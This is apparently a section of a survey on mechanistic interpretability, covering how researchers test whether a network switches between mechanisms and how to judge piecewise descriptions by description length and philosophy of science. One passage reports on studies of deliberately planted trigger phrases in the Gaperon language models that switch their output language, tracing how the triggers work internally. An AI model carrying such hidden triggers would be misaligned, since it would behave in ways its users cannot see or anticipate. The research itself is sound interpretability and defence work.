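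Most of the sharp boundaries here come from the method used to find them. A clustering algorithm puts every example in exactly one group, even if the network's processing changes gradually from one example to the next. When Rai and colleagues asked Qwen about lists of eight boxes, the circuits for neighbouring positions overlapped by 0.60 to 0.76. The overlap fell steadily with distance, to 0.41 between the first and last positions, so these overlaps don't support drawing a boundary at any particular place.

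None of the tests in the last column changes the selecting signal itself. Changing it is the strongest test but takes the most preparation, so it makes sense to run the others first.

### An order of work

A researcher can get the idea for a condition from a cluster, a fitted curve or a pattern of errors. The condition itself has to be a rule, such as "X is at most 3", that assigns a new input to a region before the network runs. A list of 400 sums doesn't qualify because it can't assign a sum that isn't on it. Rai and colleagues leave open how to assign new examples to their clusters.

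Plotting the proposed condition over all inputs also helps, because a label based on one example can be too narrow. *ADAG* (2026), which describes a method for automatically labelling traced circuits, includes a plot over 10,000 two-digit addition problems in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. One cluster of components in the circuit for 18 + 24 is labelled "sums near 42", but the plot shows that it is active for sums near both 40 and 140, consistent with a wave of period 100.

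The next step is to build inputs on which the mechanisms predict different results, as Gur-Arieh and colleagues did with their lists of names. Rival switching conditions also need inputs that separate them. In three-number addition, a small X usually goes with a small total, so a boundary that seems to depend on X might depend on the total instead. Comparing (2, 10, 10) with (5, 1, 1) separates the two conditions, because the first sum has a smaller X but a larger total.

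As in chess, a component can contribute to an answer even when changing it leaves the answer the same, so the researcher should record logits too. For 18 + 24, *ADAG* switched off each cluster in the circuit and then doubled it, one cluster at a time. None of these changes altered the model's top answer.

The next step is to test the boundary on inputs that were not used to draw it. For interchange interventions, this requires setting aside inputs, not just pairs. If a researcher randomly sets aside 30% of the pairs among 1,000 sums, every sum will still appear in hundreds of the remaining pairs. Setting aside 300 sums instead gives 300 × 299 = 89,700 ordered pairs in which both sums are new. The most useful test inputs are close to the boundary, because sums with X = 1 and X = 9 fall on opposite sides whether the boundary comes after 3 or after 6.

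A division may also score well only because smaller groups are easier to fit. To check this, the researcher runs the same procedure on random groups of the same sizes. If the division made no difference, it would have only a 1% chance of beating 99 random ones.

Bayat Makou and colleagues used an exact version of this comparison on a second task, choosing between "is" and "are". In each model, they extracted a circuit for each of three frequency bands, and they did this three times. They then tried all 6³ = 216 ways to shuffle the band labels within the extractions. After they corrected for testing five models, only one model's circuits still had a significant advantage on their own band, and it was just 1.9 percentage points.

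Transfer tests should run in both directions, because a circuit that works on another group's inputs may simply contain more components.

When circuits do transfer, the result is informative only if the test could have detected a difference. Bayat Makou and colleagues estimate that their tests had an 80% chance of detecting an advantage of 1.3 to 2.6 percentage points, depending on the model. They also trained small transformers to follow a cue token, and the same tests detected a real switch in those models.

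### Changing only the selecting signal

A proposed condition can pass all these tests even if the network doesn't use it, because it may only correlate with the property the network does use. A stronger test is to change only the internal signal that supposedly selects the mechanism, and check whether the other mechanism takes over on the same input.

Suppose a network adds X and Y first when X is at most 3, and Y and Z first when X is 4 or more. A place S inside the network holds "small" or "large". Two later places hold the partial sums P_XY and P_YZ. The network uses only P_XY when S holds "small", and only P_YZ when S holds "large".

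The base input is (3, 5, 4), so the network computes 8 + 4 = 12. The researcher copies S from (4, 5, 4), which differs only in X and lies just across the boundary. The output should still be 12, because both orders of addition give the same total. An output of 13 would suggest that S carries the value of X itself, since 4 + 5 + 4 = 13.

The unchanged answer doesn't show which order the network used, so the researcher needs a second intervention. This could copy either P_XY from (1, 9, 9), where it is 10, or P_YZ from (6, 9, 9), where it is 18.

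| S during the run | Output after copying P_XY | Output after copying P_YZ |
|---|---|---|
| "small", as in the base | 10 + 4 = 14 | 12 |
| "large", copied from (4, 5, 4) | 12 | 3 + 18 = 21 |

If the outputs in the second row match those in the first, changing S did not change the order of addition. The researcher has to change S before the network uses it, or a real selector will appear to have no effect.

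The reverse test starts from (4, 5, 4), with a total of 13, and copies S from (3, 5, 4). Copying P_XY should now give 14, and copying P_YZ should leave the answer at 13. As a control, copying S from (2, 5, 4) into (3, 5, 4) should change nothing, because both inputs are on the same side of the boundary.

The same set-up can show whether the boundary is sharp. The researcher keeps (3, 5, 4) as the base, with P_XY copied from (1, 9, 9), and copies S in turn from sums with X from 1 to 10. If the output jumps from 14 to 12 when the source's X goes from 3 to 4, the boundary is sharp and in the right place. If the logit for 14 falls gradually while the logit for 12 rises, the network is mixing the two orders.

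*Controllable Context Sensitivity and the Knob Behind It* (Minder, Du et al., 2024) reports a test close to this one in real language models. One prompt, for example, states that the capital of France is London, tells the model either to follow or to ignore this statement, and then asks for the capital. The right answer is "London" or "Paris", depending on the instruction. After fine-tuning, versions of Llama-3.1, Mistral and Gemma-2 solved the task with 85 to 95% accuracy.

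To find where each model switches between following the prompt and following its own knowledge, the researchers copied internal states between prompts that differ only in the instruction. A model with 32 layers has about 4.3 billion combinations of layers, too many to try, so they built up a set of important layers step by step. In each model, they then found a single direction in one layer that encodes which of the two the model follows.

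Changing the state along this direction changes which source the model relies on. The same change also works in versions of the models without the fine-tuning, on prompts that contain no instruction, so the fine-tuning probably didn't create the signal. Copying a whole internal state could have carried over the answer "Paris" along with the choice to ignore the prompt, but changing a single direction is unlikely to do this because one number has little room to encode the name of a city.

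### Conditions that someone planted

Researchers can check their methods for finding a switching condition on models where the condition is already known. The Gaperon language models have such a condition because their developers put harmless triggers in the training data. After a particular sequence of three Latin words, a model continues an English text in French, and after another sequence it continues in German.

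Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues (2026), in *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits*, studied versions with 1, 8 and 24 billion parameters. They compared each trigger with ten fake ones with the same number of tokens. They then copied internal states from runs with the real trigger into runs with a fake one, and found that the signal forms between 7.5% and 25% of the way through the layers.

They then ranked attention heads by how much each contributes to the trigger's effect, and separately by how much each carries the output language in ordinary text. The top ten in each ranking shared three to six heads, while chance would usually give none. The triggers therefore seem to act partly through components that the models already use to choose a language. A known switching condition doesn't guarantee that the model uses a separate mechanism on each side of it.

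The evidence is weaker for French than for German. Removing the shared heads made the models worse at predicting German but had no significant effect on French in the two larger models. Lasnier and colleagues suggest that French is a default for these models because they saw so much French in training.

*Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (Kulumba, Antoun and colleagues, 2026) traces the French trigger through the 8-billion-parameter model in more detail. In layers 3 to 7 of 32, attention heads gather information from the trigger's nine tokens at the last token's position. No head contributes more than about 3% of the effect. The signal stays at that position until the last layer, where the MLP turns it into higher logits for French words and accounts for about 62% of the effect.

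Where the signal seems to appear depends partly on how researchers corrupt the trigger for comparison. When Kulumba and colleagues replaced the trigger with random noise and restored the last position's state at layer 3, they recovered 1% of the effect. They recovered 47% when they used common English words instead. The two methods agreed closely from layer 7 onwards.

Damaging the last position at any layer removes almost all of the trigger's effect, so the signal has no other route to the output. But it can also make the text incoherent, because that position carries much more than the choice of language. Changing a single direction, as Minder and colleagues did, is more specific.

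Probes trained to tell French from English missed the signal through most of the middle and late layers, where they gave triggered text almost no chance of being French. Kulumba and colleagues suggest that the signal travels in a direction orthogonal to the one for ordinary French. Their own check weakens this claim, because ordinary French has no stable direction in layers 16 to 29.

The developers planted one exact phrase as the trigger, but the model learned a condition closer to "these three words in almost any order". The trigger worked 98.9% of the time with its words in the original order and at least 96% of the time in four of the five other orders. Completely reversing the words lowered the rate to 69.8%. When the researchers scrambled the trigger's nine tokens across the words, 12% of prompts still favoured French. Researchers could discover this looser condition only by testing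 inputs that nearly matched the trigger.

### Errors as a clue to the boundary

Errors can suggest a switching condition that nobody planted. *Failure by Interference* (Rai, Moran and colleagues, 2025) tested seven language models on closing the brackets in short lines of Python code. The right answer was always a single token made up of one, two, three or four closing brackets. All seven models were always right when the code needed one or two brackets, but most did badly with three or four. The GPT-2 models got every four-bracket prompt wrong.

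To find out why, the researchers measured which of the four tokens each attention head and neuron promotes. They call a component's mechanism sound if it is at least 70% accurate for more than one number of brackets. In CodeLlama-7b, a model for writing code, 27 of the 1,024 heads reached 70% accuracy for one number of brackets, six for two numbers and one for all four. The head that reached it for all four was almost 100% accurate on each, better than the full model's average of 96%.

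Sound mechanisms can therefore exist in a model that gives wrong answers. The researchers attribute the errors to faulty mechanisms that outweigh the sound ones. Suppose, for example, that the sound heads add 3 to the logit of the right token and faulty components add 4 to the logit of a wrong one, so the wrong token has the higher logit. Multiplying the output of the sound heads by 1.5 raises their contribution to 4.5, which gives the right token the higher logit.

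Rai and colleagues did this with factors from 1.1 to 2. In GPT-2 XL, strengthening ten heads raised accuracy from 0% to about 100% for three and four brackets. Strengthening 60 heads raised accuracy to about 100% for every model and number of brackets, except GPT-2 Small with four brackets.

The repair doesn't show which heads normally decide the answer. In Pythia-6.9b, two non-overlapping sets of four heads each brought accuracy close to 100%. Weakening the faulty components while leaving the sound ones unchanged would test the explanation more directly.

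The errors point to a boundary between two and three brackets, but they don't show that the network switches mechanisms there. Suppose the right token's logit minus the highest wrong token's logit is 2, 1, −1 and −2 for one, two, three and four brackets. Accuracy would drop from 100% to 0% between two and three brackets because the model outputs only the top token, even though the balance between the mechanisms shifts gradually. To tell a switch from a mixture, a researcher has to measure each mechanism's contribution on both sides of the boundary.

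The number of brackets may not be the right condition either. The prompts that need three closing brackets are also the first in which one "str(" appears directly inside another, as in "print(str(str(123", so the repetition could be causing the errors. Testing the models on a prompt such as "print(len(str(123", which needs three closing brackets but repeats no function, would help to separate the two explanations.

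## When a piecewise description explains and when it does not

A piecewise description of any network can be made exact by dividing the inputs finely enough. If each of the 1,000 sums that GPT-2 learned has its own region, the description for (2, 5, 4) is "output 11", the description for (2, 5, 5) is "output 12", and so on. Such a lookup table exists for every network, whatever its internal mechanism. A researcher whose algorithm fails on some inputs can always assign those inputs to a second algorithm and the remaining failures to a third, which brings the description closer to a lookup table. The fit never gets worse, so a good fit doesn't show that the network switches between mechanisms.

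### Lookup tables as behaviour and as mechanism

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, Ned Block (1981) argued that two systems could behave identically in every possible situation while only one is intelligent. His example is a machine built for the Turing test, in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a machine and a person and tries to tell them apart. The machine's programmers have stored every sensible conversation that fits into the time allowed. After each message, the machine finds a stored conversation that begins the same way and types the next line. Nobody could build this machine, since a conversation of only 100 words, with 10,000 choices for each word, has 10⁴⁰⁰ possible versions. But it would pass the test, and Block denies that it has any intelligence.

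Ben-Yami (2005), in *Behaviorism and psychologism*, agrees that the machine lacks intelligence but argues that its linguistic behaviour, rather than its internal processes, shows this. Whoever is right, the example shows the difference between using a table to record a network's behaviour, which can be done correctly for every network, and claiming that the network retrieves a stored entry for each input, which is usually false. Llama3-8B, for instance, needs far fewer neurons for addition than there are sums.

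One reply to the objection is therefore that a piecewise description makes a claim about mechanism, which interventions can refute. This reply isn't enough, because some claims about mechanism are true of every network of a certain design.

### One linear function per region

In a ReLU network, each neuron is either on, passing its input through, or off, giving zero. The inputs that share a pattern of on and off neurons form a flat-sided region, or polytope. On each region the network is exactly linear, meaning that it only multiplies its inputs by fixed numbers and adds constants. *Exact and Consistent Interpretation for Piecewise Linear Neural Networks* (2018) presents these linear functions as an exact interpretation of the network.

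A piecewise description can be a good explanation of a very small network. The three-neuron network that outputs the larger of two positive numbers has two regions, one where it outputs x₁ and one where it outputs x₂. Larger networks can have far more regions. A network with 60 neurons has 2⁶⁰ possible on/off patterns, or about 10¹⁸, although many of them may never occur. Hanin and Rolnick (2019), in *Deep ReLU Networks Have Surprisingly Few Activation Patterns*, trained small networks to recognise handwritten digits and counted the regions on flat two-dimensional slices through the space of images. The count stayed near half the square of the number of neurons, which is 1,800 for 60 neurons. But the full space of images has 784 dimensions, one per pixel, and there their theorem gives no better limit than 2⁶⁰ for a network of that size.

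Even a description with 1,800 regions would be a poor explanation if nobody could tell which region an input belongs to. In general, finding the region requires running the network to see which neurons are on, so the switching condition is as complicated as the network it should explain.

In *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (2022), Black, Sharkey and colleagues accept that polytopes are much harder to reason about than directions, and suggest grouping them. Neighbouring polytopes differ by one neuron being on or off, so they usually transform their inputs in similar ways. In an image classifier and GPT-2 small, most groups of nearby internal states had one recognisable meaning, such as a kind of animal. Polytope boundaries were also slightly denser between images of different classes than between images of the same class, but only after training. However, many directions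 kept a single meaning across the groups, so dividing into regions may often be unnecessary. Black and colleagues aren't sure that the benefits outweigh the drawbacks.

### What a division costs in bits

We can compare those benefits and drawbacks using information theory, which measures the length of a description in bits. One bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question. Describing an arbitrary division of 1,000 inputs between two models takes 1,000 bits, one per input. A threshold on a variable with ten values can go in nine places, so describing its position takes log₂ 9, or about 3 bits. Specifying the variable (X, Y or Z) and which model applies on each side takes about 3 more.

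Suppose a researcher runs one intervention on each of 1,000 sums, and each result is one of two answers. Model A takes 20 bits to state and predicts 700 of the results correctly. Reconstructing all the results from A also requires a list of the 300 inputs it gets wrong. There are about 2⁸⁷⁶ ways to choose 300 inputs out of 1,000, so the list takes about 876 bits. These numbers are invented, and they leave out the few bits needed to state the list's length.

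| Description | Models | Division | Results not predicted | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No model | 0 | 0 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| A on every input | 20 | 0 | 876 | 896 |
| A on 700 listed inputs, B on the other 300 | 40 | 876 | 0 | 916 |
| A if X is at most 7, otherwise B, with 20 exceptions | 40 | 6 | 138 | 184 |

The division by list is perfectly accurate, but its description is 20 bits longer than the one that uses A alone. The extra 20 bits are needed to state B, and the list of B's inputs is the same as the list of A's exceptions. The division by threshold makes 20 mistakes but still reduces the total description length by almost 80%. Strength, the share of inputs assigned to a non-trivial model, would be 1 for both divisions because it does not count the bits needed to state them.

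This measure also accounts for searching. If the researcher tried a million rules before finding one that worked, identifying that rule takes 20 bits. Those 20 bits are justified if the rule saves hundreds of bits, but not if it only removes two exceptions.

The length of a description, however, depends on the vocabulary. In a language with a single word for "the 300 sums on which A fails", the description of the arbitrary division would be as short as that of the threshold. The researcher therefore has to fix the vocabulary before seeing the results, or count the bits needed to define new words.

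Interchange interventions add another complication because they involve pairs of inputs. A region of 500 sums contains 249,500 ordered pairs. Suppose a model correctly predicts the results for 70% of pairs in general but for every pair in this region. Knowing the region then saves roughly 220,000 bits of exceptions, so even a list that takes 1,000 bits is worth stating. Such a saving would be good evidence that the inputs in the region have something in common inside the network, but it would not show what. Each new input would also add a bit to the list, and finding its value would require a new experiment.

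The data also have to include interventions. "It outputs a + b" is a very short and mostly correct description of Llama3-8B's answers, but it leaves out the mechanism.

### Jade and the problem of mixed categories

Philosophers of science have long disagreed about whether a category can appear in scientific laws if several different mechanisms lie behind it. In *Special Sciences*, Fodor (1974) argued that it can. Gresham's law, that bad money drives out good, applies to coins, banknotes and shells, which have no interesting physical property in common. A physicist could replace "money" with a long list of physical descriptions joined by "or", but Fodor denied that such a list names a natural kind, meaning a category that can appear in a law. The law therefore belongs to economics, even though every payment is a physical event.

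Jaegwon Kim replied in 1992 with the example of jade, a name that covers two minerals, jadeite and nephrite. If a geologist finds that a thousand samples of jade are green, but all of them turn out to be jadeite, the samples support "jadeite is green" but not "jade is green", because they are no evidence about nephrite. Kim concluded that if a category consists of unlike mechanisms, each mechanism needs its own science.

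Loewer points out in *Why is there Anything Except Physics* that both philosophers accept that physical things make up everything and that the laws of microphysics are complete in their own domain. They disagree about whether other sciences have kinds and laws of their own. In the same way, everyone in interpretability agrees that a network's weights and input determine its output, but they disagree about which larger categories explain anything.

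On Fodor's view, a network's addition can obey one set of laws even if mechanism A produces it on some sums and mechanism B on others. The piecewise description then shows how the network implements those laws and can explain why they sometimes fail, but the laws belong to a higher level. The account that merges the clock and pizza algorithms fits this pattern, since the same logarithmic growth in frequencies appears in networks with different kinds of attention.

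On Kim's view, addition in this network is two subjects that need separate study, so tests on A's inputs, however many, are no evidence about B's, and an average over both describes neither mechanism. Rosenberg (2001) gives a reason to expect such differences. Natural selection produces many mechanisms for the same function, and Rosenberg argues that they will eventually differ so much in their causes and effects that no laws cover them all. Training also selects networks by their outputs, so two mechanisms that agree on the training data could easily respond differently to damage or unusual inputs.

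However, "A here, B there" contains more information than "A or B". Jadeite has a density of about 3.3 grams per cubic centimetre and nephrite about 3.0, so a jeweller who measures a stone's density knows which mineral's properties to expect. Similarly, someone who knows a network's switching condition can predict which algorithm it will use on a new input. Kim's objection is much stronger against a description without a switching condition, such as the regions of three-number addition, because nobody can tell which region's evidence applies to a new sum.

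### Boundaries that are hard to move

*Evaluating Explanations* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) applies this kind of philosophy to interpretability. It collects the properties that make an explanation more likely to be true and rates current methods by them. Dividing inputs into clusters scores poorly because clusters alone don't describe causes. A complete record of a network's calculation on every input is causal and perfectly accurate, but it isn't simple and it treats each input separately.

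Ayonrinde and Jaburi also ask whether an explanation is hard to vary, which means that small changes make it worse. They look for a local maximum of

log(accuracy) − complexity

where accuracy is the probability that the explanation gives to the data. In bits, this is the total from the table above with a minus sign. If A's mistakes are spread evenly over the inputs on each side of the threshold, moving the boundary from 7 to 8 raises the total from 184 to about 550 bits. The division by list has no such resistance. If a result turns out differently, the researcher moves one input to the other region, and the list costs almost the same as before.

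A related fault is being ad hoc, which they measure, following the philosopher Samuel Schindler, as

P(H) − P(H | E, B)

Here H is the added assumption, E is the original explanation and B is background knowledge. Known limits of attention support adding the reflexive mechanism to the explanation of how models retrieve paired names and objects. By contrast, nothing known about addition in GPT-2 suggests that its method should change at X = 7. But the formula gives zero if background knowledge has no bearing on H, and a positive score only if it makes H less likely. That seems too lenient for a boundary added just to account for failures.

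Ayonrinde and Jaburi's rubric also marks down methods that give no preference to a unified account over "a disjunction of accounts". Their measure of co-explanation shows how much a division loses:

co-explanation = log₂ [P(all results together) / (P(result 1) × P(result 2) × ...)]

Suppose ten interventions each reveal whether a network adds X and Y first or Y and Z first, and both orders are equally likely beforehand. If the network uses one order throughout, the first result determines the other nine, and the measure is 9 bits. If it has two regions whose orders are independent, the measure is 8 bits. If every input has its own region, as in a lookup table, the measure is zero because no result helps predict another. A single well-defined division therefore loses little unity.

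### When a match is too easy to find

The description of a network also includes the translation between its internal states and the variables of a causal model. Sutter and colleagues proved that any algorithm can match any network if this translation may be arbitrarily complex.

The main assumptions are that each internal state still identifies the input it came from, that for each possible output every layer has a state that leads to it, and that the network solves the task. A translation with no limit on its complexity can then act as an enormous lookup table that identifies each state individually and replaces it with one that gives the output the algorithm predicts.

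Sutter and colleagues also show that a computer can find such translations. They used a reversible neural network to translate between Pythia models and a simple algorithm for indirect object identification, whose one variable is the order of the names. With this translation, untrained models, which can't do the task, matched the algorithm on 100% of interventions. With a linear translation, the largest model they tested came close to a perfect match only once it was fully trained. In another experiment, they fitted the neural network translation on one set of names and tested it on another, and it did badly.

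The choice of translation can create or remove a boundary in a piecewise claim. If algorithm A fits 70% of inputs under a rotation and all of them under a more flexible translation, the remaining 30% may need another algorithm or just a better translation of A. A flexible translation could also make A fit inputs on which the network uses algorithm B. A claim that the network uses A on some inputs and B on others therefore needs the same kind of translation for both algorithms, and one that works on new inputs.

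Counting bits doesn't yet solve this problem. In the addition experiments, an alignment could use up to 256 directions in a space of 4,608 dimensions. Specifying that many takes about 1.1 million independent numbers, or nearly 9 million bits at 8 bits each. The results of all 999,000 interventions for one causal model contain at most 4.8 million bits, since each result is one of 28 possible sums. By this crude count, the alignment takes more bits than the data it explains, and the 1,000 bits for dividing the inputs are negligible by comparison. A better encoding could be much shorter, but Sutter and colleagues conclude that there is no principled way to balance an alignment's complexity against its accuracy.

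### Many explanations in one small network

Restricting the translation doesn't make the explanation unique either. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons to compute XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. The network is small enough for a computer to check every circuit in it. They found 85 circuits that each compute XOR perfectly, and each circuit can be read as a series of logic gates in about 536 ways on average.

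They also started from algorithms and looked for them in the network. They tested two:

(A or B) and not (A and B)
(A and not B) or (B and not A)

Both formulas had an interchange intervention accuracy of 1, and together they had 159 perfect alignments. The second is close to a piecewise description, since it has one detector for the input (true, false) and another for (false, true). The first uses no such detectors. The usual tests therefore don't determine whether this network treats the two cases separately.

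Allowing a description to divide the inputs between algorithms makes the problem worse. If algorithms A and B both fit perfectly on 1,000 inputs, each of the 2¹⁰⁰⁰ ways to divide those inputs between them also fits perfectly. To locate a boundary, a researcher has to show that each algorithm works on its own inputs and fails on the other's.

XOR has only four inputs, apart from a small amount of added noise, so it constrains explanations much less than most tasks do. Training one network on several tasks at once reduced the number of explanations, but only up to four tasks. Widening the hidden layers from two neurons to five raised the median number of circuit readings from 38 to 910,000. Choosing the simplest explanation didn't narrow them to one either.

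Méloux and colleagues suggest that an explanation may not need to be unique if it helps people predict or control the network. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, go further and reject the idea of one true way to divide a network into parts. They would judge a division by how well it supports causal understanding, prediction and intervention. This view is reasonable for descriptions at different levels, such as neurons and whole algorithms, but it doesn't help with two descriptions at the same level when one puts the boundary at X = 3 and the other at X = 7. Those descriptions imply different algorithms for X = 5, and an intervention there could show that at least one is wrong.

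### Weights that follow from a theory

A mixture of algorithms is a more convincing description if a theory determines the weight of each algorithm in advance. The best example is from research on in-context learning, a language model's ability to pick up a task from examples in its prompt. In *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers on artificial tasks and predicted how much each would rely on memorising the training tasks versus using a general method.

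In one of their three settings, each task is an urn with its own proportions of coloured balls. The network sees balls drawn from one urn and predicts the colour of the next one. A memorising strategy, M, assumes the urn is one of those used in training. A generalising strategy, G, assumes the urn could have any proportions and relies mainly on the colours drawn so far.

As a simplified example, suppose training used two urns, one with 90% red balls and one with 20%, and the network has just seen three red balls and a blue one. M calculates that the first urn is much more likely and gives the next ball an 84% chance of being red. G adds one imaginary ball of each colour to the count, which gives 4 red out of 6, or 67%.

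Wurgaft and colleagues predict a weighted average of the two:

prediction = w × M + (1 − w) × G

The weight w depends on η, a number that compares how well the strategies fit the training data with how complex they are:

w = 1/(1 + e^(−η)), where η = γN^(1−α) ΔL − ΔK

N is the amount of training, and ΔL is how much better M predicts the training sequences than G does. ΔK is the extra complexity of M, which grows with the number of tasks M must store. The researchers estimated complexity by compressing the code and data for each strategy and raising the compressed size to a power β. If the first term of η is 1 and ΔK is 3, η is −2 and M has a weight of 12%. When more training has raised the first term to 5, η is 2 and the weight is 88%.

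The trade-off resembles the one for divisions measured in bits, where a longer description is justified only if it improves predictions. Here, though, according to the theory, training itself makes the trade-off, which explains why a network often generalises first and memorises later.

For a given setting and network design, the researchers adjusted only α, β and γ, using a subset of the training conditions. The formula then predicted the networks' outputs under the other conditions almost perfectly. In a setting based on linear regression, it explained 97% of the variance on average. The theory also predicts when memorising should overtake generalising:

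N* = (ΔK/(γΔL))^(1/(1−α))

If α were 0.5, for example, doubling ΔK with everything else fixed would quadruple the time to the crossover. In the urn experiments, the crossover time grew faster than linearly with the number of tasks, as predicted, although the last two measured points departed from the curve.

This is stronger evidence than a good fit with freely adjustable weights, because the theory could easily have been wrong about the new conditions. But the weights depend on how researchers trained the network, not on the individual input. The formula therefore predicts how much one network should memorise compared with another, but doesn't divide a single network's inputs into regions.

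Wurgaft and colleagues also compared only outputs and did not look for M or G inside a network. A network that calculates the average in a single step would give the same outputs as one that calculates both predictions and combines them, and Block's argument is about this kind of internal difference. To tell the two networks apart, researchers would have to find where each prediction is represented and change one without changing the other. The main tests of the formula also used sequences like those in training, and settings where two strategies explain nearly all of the behaviour.

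### Criteria and their remaining problems

Dividing the inputs into cases should shorten the description of the network by more bits than it takes to state the division. This criterion rules out lookup tables and lists of exceptions, but it also favours a short description, and a trained network may not have an accurate one. If a network adds using thousands of separately tuned neurons, a short account of its method is wrong.

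The division should also hold on held-out inputs. Passing this test doesn't prove that the network uses the rule, and a classifier that nobody understands can pass it too.

If a description says that a network switches from mechanism A to mechanism B, each mechanism should fail on the other's inputs. Otherwise, the boundary between them is arbitrary. But this test would wrongly reject descriptions of some redundant networks, in which A could handle B's inputs if something activated it.

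It also helps to have a reason for the boundary other than the first algorithm's failures. The restrictions on attention are such a reason in the case of paired names and objects. Real boundaries don't always have one. The Gaperon models switch to French after three specific Latin words only because their developers chose those words, and no theory of language models would have predicted it.

Researchers should choose one kind of translation before they compare algorithms, and use it for all of them. Rotations are the usual choice. If a network stores a variable in a form that no rotation can isolate, a search over rotations will miss it and may report a boundary where the network has none. A more flexible translation might find the variable, but might also find others that the network doesn't use.
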